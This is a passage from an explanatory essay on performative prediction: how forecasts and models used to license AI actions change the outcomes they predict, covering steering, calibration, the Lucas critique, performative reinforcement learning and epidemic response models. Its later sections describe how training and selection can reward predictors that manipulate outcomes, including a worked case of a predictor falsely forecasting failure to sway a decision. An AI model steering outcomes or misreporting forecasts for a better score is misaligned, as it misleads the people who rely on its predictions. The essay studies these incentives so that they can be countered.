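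| Model | θ | Predicted repayment | Actual repayment | Squared gap | Unpredictability | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit to past data | 0.1 | 60% | 63% | 0.0009 | 0.2331 | 0.2340 |
| Stable | 0.143 | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0 | 0.2296 | 0.2296 |
| Optimal | 0.25 | 75% | 67.5% | 0.0056 | 0.2194 | 0.2250 |

The optimal model has the lowest error even though its predictions are off by 7.5 percentage points. Its exaggerated predictions push repayment up to 67.5% in the long-history group and down to 32.5% in the short-history group. This makes both groups' outcomes easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds.

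### Which of them data can check

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a simple test for stability, which is to deploy the model, collect data, fit the best model to those data, and see whether it beats the deployed one. If the bank deploys the model fitted to past data, the model will predict 60% for the long-history group and the bank will observe 63%. With about 1,000 loans in that group, the difference would be two standard errors. If the bank deploys the stable model instead, refitting will give the same model, apart from sampling error. The test assumes that borrowers have finished responding when the bank collects the data.

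No such test exists for optimality, and data from a single deployment can be misleading about it. On the loans made under the stable model, the optimal model has an error of 0.2411, worse than the stable model's 0.2296. The optimal model's error would be 0.2250 if the bank deployed it, but these data don't show that. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data observed there never contradict the model that produced them.

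A bank that deployed the optimal model would see a repayment rate of 67.5% where the model predicted 75%. The best fit to the bank's records would be θ = 0.175, so retraining would move the bank away from the optimum and towards the stable model.

Checking optimality takes either many deployments or an assumption about the form of the response. If the bank knew that the response was linear, two deployments would be enough. Repayment of 63% at θ = 0.1 and 64.3% at θ = 0.143 gives ε = 0.3, and the formula then puts the optimum at θ = 0.25. But this result depends on the response staying linear up to 0.25, which is well outside the range the bank has tried.

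The choice between these targets matters little when the response is weak. With ε = 0.05, the stable θ is 0.105 and the optimal θ is 0.111. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove more generally that all stable and optimal models lie close together if small changes in the model have only small effects on the data and the loss function meets certain conditions, including curving upwards strongly enough around its minimum.

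Without such conditions, a stable model may not exist, or it can be very bad. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which the usual methods for finding stable models converge to the model with the highest performative risk. In another of its examples, the stable model is the same however strongly people respond, and it can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum.

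The third road jams when the forecast is below 0.5 and empties otherwise. It has no stable forecast, because no forecast is the best fit to the outcome it produces. Its optimal forecast is 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25. Such abrupt changes in outcome are common in practice, according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), because decision-makers often act when a prediction crosses a cut-off, as schools do when they choose which students get extra help. Licensing also uses a cut-off, so a tiny change in the predicted probability of harm can switch an action from forbidden to permitted. A single fixed model may therefore be unable to meet a validator's demand for stability.

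### Learning and steering

The identity from the first section splits performative risk into the error on existing data and a bracketed term for the effect of the response. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use it to separate two ways of predicting well. Through *learning*, a model can reduce the first term by fitting current conditions better. Through *steering*, it can make the bracketed term negative by changing the world so that its errors are smaller.

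Here are the two terms for the bank's three models, with the data from before deployment as the starting point.

| Model | Error on past data | Effect of the response | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit to past data | 0.2400 | −0.0060 | 0.2340 |
| Stable | 0.2418 | −0.0122 | 0.2296 |
| Optimal | 0.2625 | −0.0375 | 0.2250 |

The optimal model is the least accurate for borrowers as they were before deployment. Its error of 0.2625 is worse than the 0.25 from predicting 50% for everyone. It ranks first after deployment entirely because of steering.

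All three models benefit somewhat from the response, including the one that the bank fitted to past data without trying to influence anyone. A negative bracket therefore isn't evidence that anyone intended to steer outcomes or that training optimized for it. A more informative sign is that total error falls while the gap between predictions and outcomes widens. The outcomes must then have become more predictable, and the validator should find out why. Outside events can also cause this, so the validator should compare the results with those for borrowers the model doesn't affect.

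Steering becomes extreme as the response gets stronger. With ε = 0.39 and the same μ, the stable model correctly predicts that 66% of the long-history group will repay. The optimal model predicts 95%, but 78% repay.

### Accurate predictions with bad results

Calibrated predictions can also be undesirable, so the bank can't avoid the problem just by requiring calibration, even though the stable model's predictions are correct and the optimal model's are not.

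As mentioned earlier, Perdomo showed that suitable randomised forecasts can always pass demanding checks. Perdomo's abstract construction, illustrated here with a bank, shows what such forecasts may be like. A forecaster publishes a probability p that the bank will fail, and depositors react so that the true probability is p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is higher. No single forecast is exactly right. But if the forecaster publishes 0.5 half the time and a number just above 0.5 otherwise, the forecasts match outcomes on average and pass any test that treats nearly identical forecasts nearly identically.

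The bank then fails half the time, and the squared error is about 0.25, the highest that any forecast could produce. Forecasts of 0 and 1 would each have a squared error of 0.01, but the bank would fail 1% of the time after a forecast of 0 and 99% of the time after a forecast of 1. Requiring calibration therefore leads to the forecast of 0.5, while performative optimality allows either 0 or 1. Shared accuracy gives no reason to prefer 0, so that choice needs a requirement about the failures themselves.

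Perdomo also proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, a *multicalibrated* forecaster is performatively stable. Multicalibration is a strong form of calibration that requires predictions to match outcomes within each of many specified groups as well as overall. In the bank example, requiring stability as well as multicalibration therefore adds no protection.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) give a more realistic example, from medicine, in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. They imagine a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing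 tumours, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefited.

Suppose, for illustration, that the groups are equally large and that 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy. In the other group, 40% survive with it and 20% without it. Average survival was 50% when the hospital treated everyone, and it falls to 40% under the new policy. The usual measure of how well a medical model separates patients is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen non-survivor, counting ties as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the groups' outcomes are now further apart, so someone monitoring it would conclude that the model had improved.

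Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a rise in AUC can equally mean that the model helped. If the hospital had previously treated nobody and radiotherapy benefited the slow-growth group, treating that group would also widen the gap between the two groups' outcomes, this time by raising survival. In their simplified setting, which has two kinds of patient and a cut-off rule for treatment, three facts determine whether the deployment did harm: whether the predicted outcome is desirable, whether the old policy was to treat everyone or nobody, and whether the AUC went up or down. Their evidence is proofs and simulations, not patient records.

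A calibration check would have flagged this model, since it still predicts 40% survival for a group in which 20% survive. But it would also flag a model that a hospital used to find people at high risk of a heart attack and treat them successfully. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if the treatment policy stays the same for every group or changes only where the treatment makes no difference. They call such models "useless for decision-making".

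This doesn't contradict Perdomo's result, which concerns only calibration after deployment. The bank's stable model predicts 64.3%, which matches the outcomes after deployment but not the 60% in the old records. A validator who requires a model of this kind to match both the old records and the new ones is therefore requiring it to have no effect. Both requirements can be reasonable for a world model that predicts the outcome of each possible action, because it can predict 40% for treated patients and 20% for untreated ones and be right about both.

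### What minimising performative risk does to people

If accuracy after deployment isn't enough, it also matters how pursuing it affects the population. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) compares a forecaster who minimises performative risk with a naive one who predicts the most recently observed average.

In one of their examples, a drug works better when patients believe in it. It would cure 60% of patients without a forecast, but publishing one makes the cure rate 0.3 times the published rate plus 0.7 times 60%. The naive forecaster publishes 60%, and the drug cures 60%. The forecaster who minimises performative risk publishes 67.5%, and the drug cures 62.25%. More patients recover, but the published figure exaggerates the drug's effectiveness by over five percentage points, which could lead doctors to choose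 it over a better drug. If the weight on the published rate is 0.5, the risk-minimising forecast is 100%, but the drug cures only 80%.

The comparison changes when people act against the forecast. Suppose there is a 60% chance that road A will be less busy than road B if nobody publishes a forecast, and that drivers head for whichever road they expect to be emptier. With a response of strength 0.4, the naive forecast of 60% reduces the true chance to 52%. The risk-minimising forecast is 53.3%, which reduces the true chance to 54.7%. This forecast is closer to the resulting true chance than the naive forecast is, and it disturbs traffic less. However, if drivers respond strongly and the forecaster updates faster than they adapt, the forecasts that minimise long-run error can make traffic swing back and forth between the roads.

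Minimising performative risk can amplify or limit the effect on people, depending largely on whether the response confirms or defeats the predictions. Tsoy and colleagues obtain these results for a single yes-or-no variable and a linear response. They expect that the basic incentive to prefer outcomes that are easier to predict applies more widely.

### Putting the outcome into the requirement

When a world model is used to decide which actions to permit, at least one target must therefore concern what happens to people. The natural choice is to bound harm by requiring that the probability of violating the safety specification not exceed a stated limit under the policy the model would permit, after people have responded to that policy.

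A limit on diverted traffic can rule out every accurate forecast. On the first road, only forecasts of 0.2 or lower keep diverted traffic within the limit of 0.1 of capacity, but congestion after a forecast of 0.2 would be 0.7. A system that had to publish a forecast and stay within the limit would have to mislead drivers badly. The sensible decision is not to license publication, and a validator should include refusal among the options being compared.

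The specification also has to state whose outcomes count. In the loan example, average repayment across the two groups is 50% under all three models, so a limit on the overall default rate would not reveal a difference between them, but a separate limit for each group would. Among borrowers with a short employment history, 40% repaid before the bank used a model, 35.7% repay under the stable model and 32.5% under the optimal one. The stable model is well calibrated for this group, even though a larger share of them default than before the bank used a model.

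Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, suggest a way to keep the prediction separate from the objective. They consider a restricted kind of response, *outcome performativity*, in which a decision can change a person's outcome but not their features. For example, a school's decision to help a student may change whether the student graduates, but not the student's earlier test scores. The probability of the outcome for a person with features x who receives decision d is then a fixed function, p*(x, d).

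Suppose a student would graduate with probability 0.1 without help and 0.5 with it. A school that minimised the squared error of its predictions would withhold the help, because the outcome is more predictable without it (an expected error of 0.09 instead of 0.25). A school that minimised the number of students who don't graduate would give the help. Both schools can use the same two probabilities and differ only in what they minimise.

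Learning p* exactly may be impossible, because it could be arbitrarily complicated. Kim and Perdomo prove that a much simpler predictor is enough. For any specified collection of objectives and decision rules, there is a *performative omnipredictor*, a predictor whose recommended decisions are nearly as good for every objective as those of the best rule in the collection. It needn't match p* everywhere, and its size depends on the complexity of the objectives and rules, not on that of the world. They also give an algorithm for learning one from data with randomly assigned decisions.

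This fits licensing well, because a world model already takes the proposed action as an input, and a verifier can apply the safety specification separately. But the guarantee covers only the listed objectives, so the predictor may be badly wrong about an important harm that isn't on the list. The theory handles yes-or-no outcomes. It excludes strategic classification, such as when bank customers change their payment habits because a model is scoring them.

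### How training can reward steering

So far, steering has been a property of a model's results. It is a bigger concern if the process that produces the model favours steering, because a capable predictor might then find ways of influencing people that nobody anticipated.

Fitting a model to a fixed set of old records doesn't reward steering, because its predictions can't change those records. But ordinary comparison tests of deployed models can select for steering. Suppose the bank deploys its three models in three similar cities and keeps the one with the lowest error. It will keep the optimal model, with its exaggerated predictions, even though all three models came from ordinary curve fitting and nobody at the bank wanted to influence borrowers.

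David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike studied this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for changes in the data that a learning system causes itself. In simple simulations, they trained learners that were supposed to pursue only immediate reward, in an environment where giving up some reward now would bring more later. Adding an outer loop that repeatedly replaced the worse-performing learners with copies of the better ones could produce learners that gave up immediate reward, because the loop rewarded influence over the future, which the inner training was designed to ignore.

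Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves learners between copies of the environment so that a learner doesn't inherit the conditions it created. The bank can do something similar by scoring each model on loans made under the other two. The optimal model then comes last, with an average error of 0.244, and the stable model comes first, with 0.227. Krueger and colleagues tested swapping in simulations and don't guarantee that it works. It can't help if people respond so fast that a learner benefits from their response before it is moved. It also requires separate environments, which a validator may not have if the system affects a national market.

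### Scoring rules that reduce the reward for steering

Another approach changes how the predictor is scored. A scoring rule is *proper* if a predictor does best on average by reporting its actual probability estimate, and squared error is a standard example. The usual proof that a rule is proper assumes that the report doesn't affect the outcome.

A short calculation shows what happens without that assumption. Let G(p) be the average score for reporting p when p is the true probability, and let f(p) be the true probability once the forecaster has published p. The average score for publishing p is G(p) + G′(p)(f(p) − p). If the best report is not at either extreme, setting the derivative to zero shows that it satisfies

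p − f(p) = f′(p) · G′(p)/G″(p).

The left side is the forecaster's exaggeration. It is zero if the outcome doesn't respond to the forecast, because then f′ is zero. For squared error, with higher scores being better, G(p) = −p(1 − p). In the loan example f′ is 0.3, so at p = 0.75 the formula gives 0.3 × 0.5/2 = 0.075, the same 7.5 points as before.

By the same formula, picking a rule for which G′/G″ is small reduces the exaggeration. If G(p) = e^(30p), the ratio is 1/30 everywhere and the exaggeration falls to 1 point. The best report for the long-history group is then 65.7%, and 64.7% repay. However, this rule penalizes a small misreport of a given size about 8,000 times as heavily near 90% as near 60%, so a few cases with high probabilities would dominate training.

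In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues prove that when a forecast can influence the outcome, the reports with the best expected score generally don't match the forecaster's beliefs, and they bound the mismatch. For yes-or-no outcomes, if the forecast's influence has a known limit, some proper scoring rule brings the best report as close as desired to a forecast that comes true. They also prove that this is impossible when there are more than two outcomes.

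That last result seriously restricts a world model of an economy. It may matter less for the licensing decision, which can depend on a single yes-or-no question, whether the action will violate the specification. Even then, a forecast can be accurate and self-consistent without being good. If depositors are nervous enough, either a 2% or a 95% forecast of a bank's failure could prove accurate, and the scoring rule gives no reason to prefer the 2% forecast.

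### Predicting as if nobody will read the answer

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke's *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) proposes a more drastic solution for oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. A random device occasionally hides the *counterfactual oracle*'s answer from everyone, and the oracle is scored only on these hidden answers. Since nobody reads the answers that count, the oracle can't improve its score by influencing readers. This assumes that the hiding works, that the oracle is trained to maximize only its score on the current question, and that hidden answers are frequent enough to learn from.

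A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if its answer stayed hidden, so it is useful for predicting outcomes without intervention. But if a validator wants to know how drivers on the first road will respond to a published forecast, its prediction is still 0.8, the same as the historical record.

Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lets predictions influence decisions but removes the predictor's reward for that influence. Hudson considers a decision-maker who asks for a prediction about each available action and then chooses one. Suppose action A succeeds 70% of the time and action B succeeds 5% of the time. A single predictor scored by squared error has an expected error of 0.21 if the decision-maker chooses A and 0.0475 if they choose B. It can therefore improve its score by falsely predicting that A will fail, so that the decision-maker chooses B.

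In Hudson's scheme, several predictors are scored relative to one another, so one's gain is another's loss. If two predictors both have accurate information and report it truthfully, their scores are equal whichever action the decision-maker chooses, and neither benefits from making the outcome more predictable. If one of them falsely gives A a 0% chance and the decision-maker chooses A anyway, that predictor loses, with an expected penalty of 0.70 against the other's 0.21. Hudson proves that this competition removes the incentive to influence the choice, and reports that in toy-environment experiments it also undid manipulation that predictors had learned.

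The same subtraction works on the loan example. Suppose that two predictors choose θ₁ and θ₂, and that the bank sets its terms using the average. The unpredictability of repayment affects both errors equally and cancels. What remains of the difference is

(1 − ε)(θ₁² − θ₂²) − 2μ(θ₁ − θ₂).

The first predictor does best with θ₁ = μ/(1 − ε), or 0.143, whatever θ₂ is, and the same holds for the second. When the two compete, exaggerating as the optimal model does is a losing strategy, so both end up with the stable model.

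This argument holds only if the predictors have similar information. If one has more information about a particular action, it gains when the decision-maker chooses that action. Predictors trained on the same records may also miss the same things, so their agreement would not be evidence that either is right. A stable prediction can still be harmful, as it is for the borrowers with a short employment history.

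### A predictor without a stake in the outcome

LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, is pursuing a broader version of this idea called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and colleagues, describes the design. One part of the system generates theories that could explain the observed data, and another uses them to answer questions, weighting each theory by its probability given the data. The system is trained to give this weighted answer, which is fixed in advance by the data and the starting assumptions, so it cannot raise its score by changing the world. One intended use is a form of licensing, in which the system acts as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI system's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

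The case for the design assumes that training produces approximately correct probabilities. A large neural network's estimates may be less accurate than that, and the errors could be worst in unfamiliar situations. The developers could also reintroduce the problem by comparing several deployed versions and keeping the one with the lowest error. The question must also be precise. The answer to "Will this action cause harm?" depends on whether the guardrail permits the action, so the guardrail should estimate the harm that would follow if the action were permitted.

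Still, a predictor of this kind would handle the two roads better than a model fitted to the record. Suppose it initially treats every response slope between −0.2 and 0.8 as equally likely. Publishing a forecast of 0.8 violates the limit on diverted traffic if the slope is above 0.125, so the probability of a violation is 0.675 and the guardrail would block the licence. That probability comes entirely from the initial assumption about the slope, and only evidence about how drivers respond could replace it.

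## Building the response into the world model

To check a bound on a policy's harm before the policy takes effect, a validator needs a prediction of how people will respond to it. The world model therefore needs a *response model*, the part that predicts how people or institutions will change their behaviour when the policy changes.

### The same action under a different policy

Many world models already take the proposed action as an input, but this may not be enough. *Business World Model* (Pang and Sayama, 2026) describes a model of a company's customers that an AI system consults before starting a marketing campaign. In one example, a subscription company wants to lose fewer paying subscribers but will accept a revenue loss of at most 0.01%. One campaign the model might propose is a 10% discount for better-off subscribers who seem likely to leave, with a predicted revenue loss of zero.

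Suppose the prediction is right for a single unexpected campaign. If the company keeps running such campaigns, some subscribers will learn that threatening to leave earns a discount. When everyone pays the same price, a 10% discount for one subscriber in a thousand costs 0.01% of revenue, so one bluffer in a thousand uses up the whole allowance. The action is still the one the model took as an input, but subscribers now expect a different policy. Pang and Sayama's design feeds new observations back into the model, so its predictions could eventually reflect the bluffing, but only after the company had run the campaigns.

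World models usually describe change with *transition probabilities*, written P(s′ | s, a), which give the probability that the system moves from state s to state s′ when the AI system takes action a. If people respond to the policy they expect, these probabilities also depend on the policy π, so the model needs P_π(s′ | s, a) instead. The same action in the same state can then have different results under different policies.

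Economists know this problem as the Lucas critique. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that the large statistical models governments used to compare economic policies were unsuited to that purpose, however well they forecast. One of his examples is the investment tax credit, which lets a firm deduct part of the price of new equipment from its tax bill. A leading study by Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how much such credits raise investment, implicitly treating every tax change as permanent. But governments use the credit against recessions because it is temporary, which gives firms a reason to buy equipment before it expires.

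Lucas uses a cost of capital of 14% a year and depreciation of 15%. Without a credit, using a machine priced at 100 for a year costs 14 in interest and 15 in lost value, or 29. This leaves out the tax on profits, which doesn't affect the comparison. With a permanent 10% credit, the firm pays 90, which comes to 102.6 with interest. A year later the machine is worth 76.5, because a buyer could get a new one at the same discount, so the year's use costs 26.1. If the credit is certain to end after a year, the used machine is worth 85, and the year's use costs 17.6.

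| What firms expect | Cost of a year's use, credit off | Cost of a year's use, credit on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost never offered, then permanent | 29 | 26.1 | 2.9 |
| Off for five years on average, then on for one | 30.7 | 17.6 | 13.1 |
| On every other year | 37.5 | 17.6 | 19.9 |

In Lucas's model, the amount of equipment firms want rises in proportion to the fall in this cost. Switching on the same 10% credit therefore has about 4.5 times the standard effect in the second row and about 7 times in the third. Lucas thought the true ratio would be somewhat smaller, since firms don't adjust fully within a year, but the error would still be large.

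In the years covered by the "credit off" column, the government takes no action, but the cost is still higher than 29 if firms expect a credit soon, because a machine bought now will lose value when the credit arrives. Firms therefore wait, and investment is lower than it would be if nobody expected a credit. So if people already know an AI system's policy, the periods in which it does nothing are a poor baseline for judging its actions.

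Lucas concluded that the modeller has to estimate how behaviour varies with the policy, instead of estimating behaviour once and holding it fixed. He thought this was feasible only for policies that people understand. If a government makes unannounced decisions with no discernible pattern, people learn about them gradually and unsystematically, and nobody can forecast their response. The same reasoning favours licensing an AI system with a fixed, published policy over one whose policy changes with each retraining.

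### Replies to the critique

Some economists kept the existing models and changed only the expectations in them. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* assumed that people form their expectations rationally and re-simulated versions of two models of the American economy, the St. Louis Federal Reserve model and the FRB-MIT-Penn model, under different constant rates of money growth. This change takes little work, but the resulting predictions are no more reliable than the assumption of rational expectations.

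Others set out to test the critique. Lucas showed that relationships may shift when policy does, but some may stay stable, and Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard named this stability *super exogeneity* in 1983. To test for it, an economist finds dates when policy clearly changed and checks whether the relationship changed as well. Neil Ericsson and John Irons reviewed the evidence in *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (1995) and found little to suggest that the critique matters in practice.

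That would be reassuring if the tests were good at finding shifts. In *Testing for the Lucas Critique* (2001), Jesper Lindé applied them to simulated data from an economic model in which behaviour depended on policy, and found that they often missed this dependence in samples of realistic size. Suppose, for illustration, that a test detects a real shift 30% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. A validator who initially thought it 50% likely that behaviour depends on the policy should still put the probability at 0.7/(0.7 + 0.95), or about 42%, after the relationship passes. A pass is also evidence only about policy changes like those in the historical record.

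In *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, McKay and Wolf (2023) use past policy shocks, meaning surprise departures from the usual rule, to work out what would have happened under a different rule. The shocks have to differ in what they led people to expect about later policy.

A made-up case with two years shows how this works. After a rise in oil prices, a central bank raises interest rates by 1 point this year and 0.5 next year, and inflation goes up by 1 point this year. What would inflation have been if the bank had left rates alone? Two earlier surprises can help to answer this:

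- In one, the bank raised rates by 1 point for a single year, and inflation that year fell by 0.2 points.
- In the other, it raised them by 1 point and announced that they would stay up for a second year, and inflation in the first year fell by 0.6 points.

Combining half of each surprise gives the path of 1 point and then 0.5, and lowers first-year inflation by 0.4 points. Without the bank's response, inflation would therefore have risen by 1.4 points. An older method by Christopher Sims and Tao Zha needs only one kind of shock and imposes a new surprise each year. Using only the one-year surprise, it would give 1.2 points, because people in the first year would not expect the second year's rates.

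McKay and Wolf prove that their method avoids the Lucas critique under two main assumptions. Effects must be linear, so that doubling a shock doubles its effect. Policy must also influence people only through the path they expect for the policy instrument (here the interest rate), whether a rule or a surprise produced that path. An exact answer would require a separate shock for every future period, so in practice they choose the combination of known shocks that comes closest to the new rule. With two published series of monetary shocks, they could closely imitate several alternative rules, but not a rule that held the interest rate constant.

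An AI system that sets prices or interest rates could get useful evidence this way, because people have often changed them before. But the second assumption fails if people learn something from the action itself. If a pricing system raises the price of fuel and drivers take this as a sign of a coming shortage, they will fill their tanks. McKay and Wolf name this kind of situation, where the policymaker knows things the public doesn't, as the main exception. They also expect the method to work poorly for policies that change the economy's long-run position, such as a new inflation target.

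Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* discusses an argument by Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon that Lucas's own remedy is open to the same critique. If rules can change, sensible people will respond to that possibility as well as to the current rule. A company that thinks a regulator will soon withdraw an AI system's licence may not bother to adapt to the system, so the company's behaviour during a trial would be a poor guide to its behaviour under a permanent licence.

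### Dynamics that depend on the policy

Economists usually derive P_π from assumptions about what people want. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) do not specify how P_π arises, and ask what a learning system can achieve when its environment responds to its policy. In reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy that collects as much reward as possible over a sequence of decisions. In their setting, both the transition probabilities and the rewards depend on the deployed policy.

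The definitions of stability and optimality carry over from prediction. A policy is performatively stable if no other policy would earn more reward in the environment that the original policy produces. It is performatively optimal if no other policy would earn more reward when each policy is evaluated in the environment it produces.

Mandal and colleagues give a small numerical example in which the two differ, and it can be interpreted as a case of factory inspections. Each day, an AI system inspects a factory with probability θ. The reward is 0.5 − 0.2θ on a day with an inspection, because frequent inspections leave few violations to catch, and 0.5 + 0.2θ on a day without one, because a factory that expects inspections behaves better.

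If the system never inspects, both actions are worth 0.5, so neither is better and the policy is stable. If it inspects a quarter of the time, a day without an inspection is worth 0.55 and a day with one is worth 0.45, for an average of 0.525. This policy is optimal but not stable, because a system retrained on these data would learn that inspections are worth less and stop doing them. The factory would then return to its earlier behavior.

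The example also shows why trying out each action under the old policy isn't enough. Suppose a validator tests a few surprise inspections when there are normally none. The validator correctly measures 0.5 for both actions, and a model fitted to these results predicts 0.5 for every policy, even though inspecting every day would earn 0.3.

The theory says when repeated retraining settles down. Mandal and colleagues assume that the rewards and transition probabilities have bounded sensitivities, ε_r and ε_p, to changes in how often the policy visits each combination of state and action. A stable pattern of visits then always exists. To guarantee that retraining reaches one, they add a penalty for concentrating on a few combinations, which makes the policy change less from round to round. The weight on the penalty must satisfy

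λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴,

where S is the number of states and γ is the discount factor, the weight on next period's reward relative to this one's.

The penalty can be very large. With ten states, two actions, γ = 0.9, rewards that don't respond and ε_p = 0.01, λ has to be above about 1.9 million. The penalty then comes to more than 4 million, while the total reward can't exceed 10 if each period's reward is at most 1. A system trained this way would almost ignore the reward. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so retraining may well settle with a much smaller penalty, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

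Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, replace the dependence on the number of states with one on the number of features that describe them, which matters for any realistic system. But they assume that rewards and transitions are linear in features the modeller already knows. Their guarantee also requires the sensitivity of the transitions to be below a fixed limit. If people respond too strongly, no penalty is large enough for the guarantee to hold.

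All of this assumes that the surroundings respond fully as soon as a policy takes effect. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) let the surroundings depend on both the current policy and the previous round's surroundings. If the system keeps the same policy, the surroundings approach a limit, provided that the influence of the past shrinks each round. If 90% of the remaining gap to that limit carries over each round, the response covers only 27% of the distance in three rounds and takes 22 rounds to cover 90%. With 50% carrying over, it takes only four rounds to cover 90%.

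Rank and colleagues compare retraining every round with retraining after several rounds, and propose a method that waits but learns from the data of all those rounds. In their simulations it settled significantly faster than the older methods. Their assumption that the surroundings end up in the same state wherever they started matters more for validation, because it excludes lasting damage such as a bank failure or a lost habit of trust. If a policy causes such damage, withdrawing it won't restore the earlier world, and the theory can't be used to predict this.

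Until recently, research in this area aimed at stable policies. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives an algorithm that finds an approximately optimal policy in reasonable computing time. The algorithm deploys slightly different policies, compares the results and adjusts the policy in the direction that improves them, so it measures the response instead of taking it as given. In the inspection example, it could find that a few more inspections raise the average reward.

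Chen and Huang's guarantee requires more than bounded sensitivity. The response must change smoothly with the policy, which excludes sudden tipping points, and a bonus for random behaviour must outweigh the response. The policy is then optimal for the reward plus the bonus, but may not be optimal for the reward alone. Every state must also occur with at least some minimum frequency under every policy, so if the model includes a catastrophic state, the system must keep visiting it.

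### Epidemics under a published rule

Epidemic control is a good test for response models because people's behaviour affects how fast a disease spreads, and most of that behaviour is not observed directly. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (Memon, Su and colleagues, 2026) proposes a world model whose hidden state includes infections, immunity, contacts and behaviour such as compliance and perceived risk. In the model, interventions work mainly by changing behaviour. A separate part of the model represents how the hidden state produces the official data, because a policy can change who gets tested and what people report.

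This is a considerable improvement on treating behaviour as a fixed parameter, but the framework's transition probabilities still depend only on the state and the current action. That can be adequate if the hidden state includes what people expect the authorities to do next, since a change of policy then works by changing the state. However, the model has to learn how expectations form, and it can't learn this from a period in which the policy never changed.

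Consider a city where weekly cases grow by a factor of 1.5 when bars and restaurants are open and shrink when they are closed. Earlier closures came without warning. An AI system will now follow a published rule that closes venues the week after cases pass a threshold. Hospitals can cope with 1,600 new cases a week. If the threshold is 1,000, a model fitted to past data predicts 1,500 cases in the last open week, within the hospitals' limit.

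But anyone who follows the case numbers can now expect a closure, so some people who would have gone out next week will go out this week. If a fifth of next week's visits move forward and infections rise in proportion to visits, the growth factor is 1.8 and the city has 1,800 cases. The error occurs in a week when the system takes no action, and even a model that predicts the effect of closures perfectly would make it.

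The share of visits that move forward must be below about 6.7% to keep within the limit when the rule triggers at 1,000. A response model has to predict whether the share will be that low. The table compares three ways to build such a model.

| Response model | Evidence that would refute it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Derived from people's goals and constraints | A change of policy to which people responded differently from what the model predicted in advance | Someone must specify what people want, what they know and what they expect |
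| Learned from simulated people | A real experiment, unknown to the simulator, whose effect differs from the simulated one by more than the decision can tolerate | Simulation is cheap, but each new use needs real experiments as a check |
| A set of possible behaviours | A single reliable observation outside the set | The verifier forbids some actions that would have been safe |

### Deriving the response from goals and constraints

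Lucas's tax example uses this approach, which can predict responses to untried policies. In the epidemic, a modeller would assume that people value an evening out, dislike the risk of infection and know the rule. The model then predicts a rush before a closure, and a bigger rush before a long closure than before a short one. Records of people's movements before expected closures could contradict either prediction.

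The modeller can adjust the assumed goals afterwards to explain any result. If the model predicts a rush and none appears, the modeller can say that people feared the disease more than the model assumed. A test is therefore informative only if the modeller fixes the goals and their strength before looking at the response.

Deriving behaviour from goals doesn't by itself make a model more stable. In *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?* (1999), Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer compared models of the American economy across changes in monetary policy. Some models built on forward-looking, optimising behaviour, which should have been protected from the Lucas critique, were less stable than simpler ones fitted to past patterns. The forward-looking models may have been wrong about how people form expectations.

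### Simulating people with language models

A modeller can instead describe a person and a situation to a language model, ask what the person would do, and repeat this for thousands of invented people. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate participants in 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85. Accuracy was as high for unpublished studies, so the model wasn't just reproducing results from its training data.

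This is impressive, but correlation doesn't measure whether the effects are the right size. Suppose the true share of visits moved forward is 4%, 8% and 12% under three versions of the closing rule, and a simulation gives 2%, 4% and 6%. The correlation is perfect, yet the simulation puts all three rules below the limit of 6.7%, when two are above it.

Other tests have gone less well. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (2025), Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of survey participants from detailed information about each person, then compared the twins' answers with the participants' own in 19 new studies. The average correlation was only about 0.2. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because errors about individuals can cancel out in an average. But the errors are a problem if the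 safety specification protects a small group, or if a few unusual people do most of the harm.

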